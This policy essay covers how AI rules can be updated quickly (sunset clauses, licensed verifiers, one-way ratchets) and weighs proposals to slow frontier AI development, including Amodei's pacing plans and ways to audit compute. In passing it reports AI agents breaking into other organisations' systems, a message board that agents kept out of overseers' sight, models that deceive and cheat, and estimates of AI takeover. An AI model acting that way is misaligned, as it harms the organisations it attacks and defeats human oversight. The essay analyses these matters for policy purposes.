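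A sunset clause forces a decision more reliably, but it gives an advantage to whoever wants the law to end. A US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists expired in July 2023, and inspections stopped. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate. Renewal can also become routine. The USA PATRIOT Act set expiry dates for 16 of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

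Expiry dates suit emergency orders, because an agency has issued them on little evidence and should have to justify them again. For a lasting duty such as incident reporting, a required review is safer, because the duty stays in force even if legislators are too busy or deadlocked to act.

### Licensed private verifiers

A government can also license private organisations to write detailed requirements and check whether companies meet them. Ball proposes this for frontier AI, developing an earlier idea by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. A legislature would create a commission to license several of these organisations, called verifiers, which would compete with each other. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety standards and undergo an audit every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when a user misused its model. It would lose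 this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the verifier withdrew its certificate.

The verifiers could update their requirements without a legislative vote. Ball argues that this matters because developers change their models almost every week, and because thresholds based on a model's characteristics had already missed the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Competition would also give verifiers a reason to find cheaper and better tests, perhaps by using AI to write them. An open-weight developer might choose a verifier that specialises in downloadable models.

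Competition could also reward lenient verifiers, since developers choose their own. Ball's safeguard against this is collective punishment. If a verifier ignores violations, the commission can withdraw its licence, and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid a verifier with careless clients.

The threat has to be believable to work. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $5 million a year and legal protection is worth $100 million. The developer gains by choosing that verifier unless the yearly chance of losing the protection is above 5%. The commission may also hesitate to use its power against a large verifier, because that would remove protection from developers that had done nothing wrong. Financial auditing had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Only four large international firms remained, and US prosecutors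 were reluctant to risk destroying another.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better safeguard. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

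That is unusually strong evidence, but it concerns smokestacks, where a second measurement can show that the first was wrong, whereas two honest experts may disagree about an AI model. Assigning verifiers at random would also remove much of the competition that Ball values. A compromise would let developers choose a verifier but pay it through a common fund, while the commission repeated a random sample of the verifier's tests.

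California adopted parts of the idea in two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

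Other governments are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a feasibility study of such a system, as DLA Piper (2026) reports, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom. In June 2026, two US representatives published a draft under which a federal AI standards centre would license verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that a verifier would report a dangerous or non-compliant system to the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then go to court. This would leave the power to punish with public officials, unlike a system in which a private body alone decides whether a company keeps its protection.

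Money is likely to be a problem from the start. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California is to certify its verifiers by 2028, and that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, which took $400,000 worth of computing on AI models. A verifier that can't afford to test a model without the developer's help is not fully independent, however honest its staff are. A common fund could pay for computing as well as salaries.

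### Rules that can only tighten

A device that makes a rule easy to strengthen usually makes it easy to weaken too. The table shows who controls each device and whether people outside the organisation can check the reason for a change. The last two columns are judgements about typical cases.

| Device | Who decides | Can outsiders check the signal? | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | Regulator | Largely, through independent accident investigations | Both |
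| Temporary drug control | Agency | Partly, since much of the evidence comes from police and laboratories | Tighter, then expires |
| Montreal adjustment | Governments jointly | Yes, through air samples and published science | Mostly tighter |
| If-then commitment | Developer | Rarely | Both |
| Five-year air quality review | Agency | Yes, through published research | Both |
| Licensed verifier | Private body | Depends on what it publishes | Both |

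Each of these devices moves decisions away from elected legislators, which is a loss even when it saves time. The Supreme Court accepted temporary drug control in 1991 because Congress had limited when and how the agency could use it. In 2024 the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a US agency that stretches an old, general law to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court. Legislators who want quick updates have to say clearly what the agency may and may not change.

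Rules could also allow changes in only one direction. US law, for example, forbids the Department of Energy from weakening its efficiency standards for household appliances. A similar restriction for AI would prevent the kind of loosening that Zhu found in developers' safety frameworks, but it would also prevent regulators from relaxing rules that turned out to be too strict.

Suppose the right level of strictness is 100, and each review estimates it with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. A rule that can move both ways will average 100. A ratchet, which can only tighten, keeps the highest estimate so far, and after ten reviews that averages about 115. If lobbying lowers every estimate by 15, the first rule averages 85 and the ratchet about 100. A ratchet is therefore most useful when pressure comes mainly from the side that wants looser rules, and it does the most harm when reviewers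 are honest but uncertain.

A 1958 US food law is an example of the second problem. It banned any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban came to cover pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk. Regulators could not relax it, and Congress did not change the law for pesticides until 1996. A similar ban on any AI model that gives "any help" with a dangerous task could eventually cover an ordinary chemistry tutor.

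Both problems are likely with AI, since companies press for looser rules and nobody yet knows how strict the rules should be. Separate procedures for tightening and loosening rules would work better than a ban on loosening. A regulator could tighten a requirement at once, but the change would expire after a year unless a review confirmed it. Loosening a requirement would need published evidence, an opinion from experts who don't work for the companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 90 days for objections. This resembles the approach to model patches in which developers can add restrictions immediately but need approval to remove them.

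Some changes loosen one part of a requirement and tighten another. A regulator might drop a test that models have learned to recognise and add a harder one, or a company might offer more reporting in exchange for a higher threshold. A law could treat these mixed changes as loosening, as Zhu did. The regulator could still introduce the harder test immediately, but would have to keep running the old one until the waiting period ended.

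## Slowing AI development so that institutions can respond

Slowing AI development can narrow the gap between AI and its safeguards, as can rules that people can revise quickly. In the feedback equation described earlier, the smallest steady gap depends on how fast the need for safeguards grows, multiplied by the delay in responding. Halving the pace of development would therefore help as much as halving the delay. Slower development would also help every legislature and standards committee at once, whereas a quicker procedure helps only the institution that adopts it.

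On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because of competition, no company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

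Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324. Soon after publication, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

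The letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about speed, but it contains little about what to do, partly because more people will sign a vaguer request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter understated the danger of extinction.

On 3 September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws called on developers to negotiate a common pace of development immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not want the agreement to replace legislation.

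### Amodei's three steps

Nine days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which worried him even though it did little damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not give a calculation for this forecast.

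His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
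3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls.

Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators and has since begun working with them. The White House Accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to find out why.

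### Five principles and a voluntary delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
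3. Every frontier developer has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period ends. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. A company may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

This goes well beyond his June proposal, which focused on pre-release tests. It also fits the summer's intrusions better because it covers internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and should not shield companies from lawsuits.

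Anthropic also adopted some measures voluntarily. It postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and better align the model with its developers' intentions. No incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it in the meantime.

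Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the 14-day one.

### Why six weeks may become two or three days

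Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

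The estimate is so short because research continues during the delay. According to the group, AI progress depends on computing power for training and experiments, and on the work of both people and AI systems. Postponing one training run interrupts only part of this progress. Staff can keep testing ideas with the models they have, and the delayed run can use whatever they learn. The capabilities that worry Lifland most would come from later models, which depend on all the research done up to then.

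A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Six weeks without it would then cost about

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of research. The 6% is an invented figure that happens to fit the estimate, and the group's own model is far more detailed.

The 14-day wait is shorter but may slow progress more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Researchers would always work with tools two weeks out of date, which would slow them more as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures.

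| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |
| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself extremely fast |

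These estimates are very uncertain, and the group that made them wants a much longer slowdown. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The size of the effect also depends on whether better research methods can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that finding better methods depends on computing power for experiments. In that model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

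Two or three extra days are almost useless to a legislature. California needed about a year to turn SB 53 from a bill into a law in force, and EU legislators needed 32 months to agree on the AI Act. Even after Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress took almost eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts. Of the measures in the table, only the limit on computing power might provide enough time for a quick statute.

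That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did not postpone the training run to help legislators. A security team can do a lot in six weeks, and the new model will not exist until that work is further along. The delay gives the company's fast controls time to catch up but does very little for slow ones such as legislation.

### Why companies may need government help to slow down

A company can legally slow down alone, but the law may prevent several companies from agreeing to slow down. US competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to improve their models more slowly, a prosecutor could argue that they were denying customers better products, and customers could sue for three times their losses. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.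 Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also mentioned antitrust problems.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. An American engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap work could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that courts applying antitrust law can't consider whether competition itself is good or bad. Prosecutors also have reason to be suspicious of companies that agree on how fast to develop a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

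AI companies can safely lobby together for a law that slows them all, because the courts protect joint lobbying. Negotiating the pace themselves, as Bores and colleagues asked them to, is riskier. A request from state legislators does not exempt the companies from federal antitrust law.

Under the Defense Production Act, the federal government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did in 2020 for companies supplying medical equipment during the pandemic. The Attorney General has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. But a court might doubt that a law meant to help produce things for national defence covers an agreement to hold a product back. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for AI safety, or impose one pace on all developers so that they wouldn't need an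 agreement. Either would be clearer, but both require the kind of statute that the slowdown is meant to allow time for.

An exemption should cover only the agreed limit and the information needed to check it. Otherwise, companies that meet to discuss training schedules could also discuss prices or customers.

### How outsiders could check the pace

An auditor has to check different things depending on how the slowdown works. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on the resources that go into AI, limits on how much progress a company may make at a time, and safety standards that a company has to meet before going further.

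| Method | Example | What auditors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research | Records of the work done on the company's chips | A company can disguise research as something else |
| Speed limit | No new model in AI research for 60 to 90 days | Which models staff use, and for what | Developers keep retraining models, so it may be unclear when a model is new |
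| Safety standard | No training or release without convincing evidence of safety | The company's evidence | Experts may not agree on what is convincing |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for checking a resource limit. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and whether the results fed into training. AI systems and people would then classify each job as capabilities work or something else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In a hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. After a reallocation, it spends 19% on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers. The company could keep earning money from its existing models while it slowed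 its capabilities research.

Classifying research as safety or capabilities is the weak point, because a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. For instance, teaching a model to notice its own mistakes makes it safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish nearly everything they do with the resources reserved for safety research. A company that used these resources for capabilities research would then give the results to its competitors. However, it might also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

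Safety standards target the danger more directly than resource limits do, but Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve weak arguments and make risky work look legitimate. Westover also compares waiting for proof of danger to braking only at the edge of a cliff. A resource limit avoids this by slowing every company early, but it also slows harmless research.

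All three methods would rely heavily on people inside the company. Embedded evaluators can question staff and read records while work is under way, and doing so might have revealed the agents' message board at OpenAI before July. But if the company can ask evaluators to leave, they are most at risk of losing access after finding something serious. A law could require companies to give evaluators access, as Amodei proposes.

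### What a binding pause would require

A binding pause could begin in one country. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is for the US government to make frontier developers use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training or experiments. The group thinks the government could require this almost immediately. That may be true in practice, since Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay a full release. But no federal statute expressly lets an agency ration computing power, so companies could challenge such an order in court.

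A lasting pause would need other countries to join, especially China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because the governments don't trust each other, much of the proposal is about verifying compliance.

To enforce a slowdown, inspectors would have to know where the large collections of AI chips are and what each one is doing. Few companies can make advanced chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, which makes part of this task easier. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this supply chain a significant source of leverage. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory,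 but they would also have to find those already sold.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the network connections between chips, since training a large model requires far more communication between chips than using one to answer customers. Engineers have not yet made such devices reliable enough for rival governments to trust. If a pause began before they were ready, the group says, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

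A limit on the size of training runs, like the compute thresholds in the state laws, becomes less effective as methods improve. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. Restricting research is harder to enforce because a researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard.

The agreement would also need to end safely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that when governments suddenly lift a restriction on training, or companies evade it, a burst of rapid progress follows if AI development can catch up with where it would have been. Such a burst is more likely if companies keep buying chips during the pause. Governments could reduce the danger by also limiting chip production or by gradually raising the permitted training size.

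### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, doesn't think Amodei should set the pace of frontier AI development (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without a government mandate to depend on money from people invested in the company, or to earn so much less than its staff that they eventually apply for jobs there. He wants the government to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold developers liable for harm.

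Amodei answers part of this in the November essay, since he now wants legislators to make the evaluators compulsory and preserve liability. He doesn't answer the objection about pay, and legal powers alone may not keep inspectors independent. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Paying evaluators from a common fund and moving them between companies would help. Karpf's strongest point, about who writes the rules, applies even if Amodei's proposals are good.

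Parekh recounts that the Trump administration had a different objection, calling the September plan a hoax. Axios reported in July that American policymakers feared China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. By that estimate, the United States could slow down briefly and stay ahead, but stopping for a year would use up its whole lead. The group adds that racing ahead with poor security may not preserve the lead either, because China could steal the results.

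Lifland sees this as a reason to seek an agreement with China rather than keep racing. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate, because he doubts that anyone will learn to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project gives a 75% chance of an AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and about 40% if the United States regulates alone. These numbers are guesses, but even readers who think they are far too high can see why the group considers a slowdown in one country inadequate.

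Others doubt that a pause would be temporary. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk. Amodei also thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. Katja Grace (2026) replies in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is so valuable, and that regulating too much does very little harm compared with regulating too little. Her argument is strong if extinction is a serious possibility, but a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover would still have reason to object to calling the harm small.

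In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise its wards each time a better model appears. If this is right, institutions already have more time to respond than test scores suggest. The argument is persuasive for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as job losses. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems before any customer had adopted them.

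### What to do with the time

The proposals differ at least as much in how people would use the time as in how much they would gain.

| Proposal | Time sought | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A year or two | Alignment research, safeguards and public debate |
| Larsen and Dean | About a year | Putting a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Preventing superintelligence in the meantime |
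| Leicht | As much as institutions need | Letting cyber defenders, companies and legislators adapt |
| Kapoor and colleagues | No fixed delay | Institutional reform and making society more resilient |

Amodei's list is most useful to developers, who already have the staff and models for alignment research. The public debate he mentions has no comparable plan or organisation behind it. Larsen and Dean are more specific about the policy they want, but a year is little time to negotiate an arms-control agreement, let alone build the means to verify it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's longer-term plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

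Leicht thinks slower progress could reduce the need for other regulation, because people would have time to repair weaknesses before the next model arrived. For example, a bank could fix the flaws one model had found before criminals obtained a similar model without safeguards. But a bank that expects the slowdown to be extended again may put off the repairs. Companies likewise had less reason to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties once a postponement looked likely.

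A government could reduce that problem by publishing a list of work to finish during the slowdown. In the United States, the list might include a statutory right for evaluators to enter companies, a staffed testing agency and a rule for reporting unauthorised access by AI agents. If the slowdown lasted a year from January 2027, Congress could draft that law using California's first summary of incidents, which is due the same month. Congress would barely have time to hold hearings on the summary if the slowdown lasted only six weeks.
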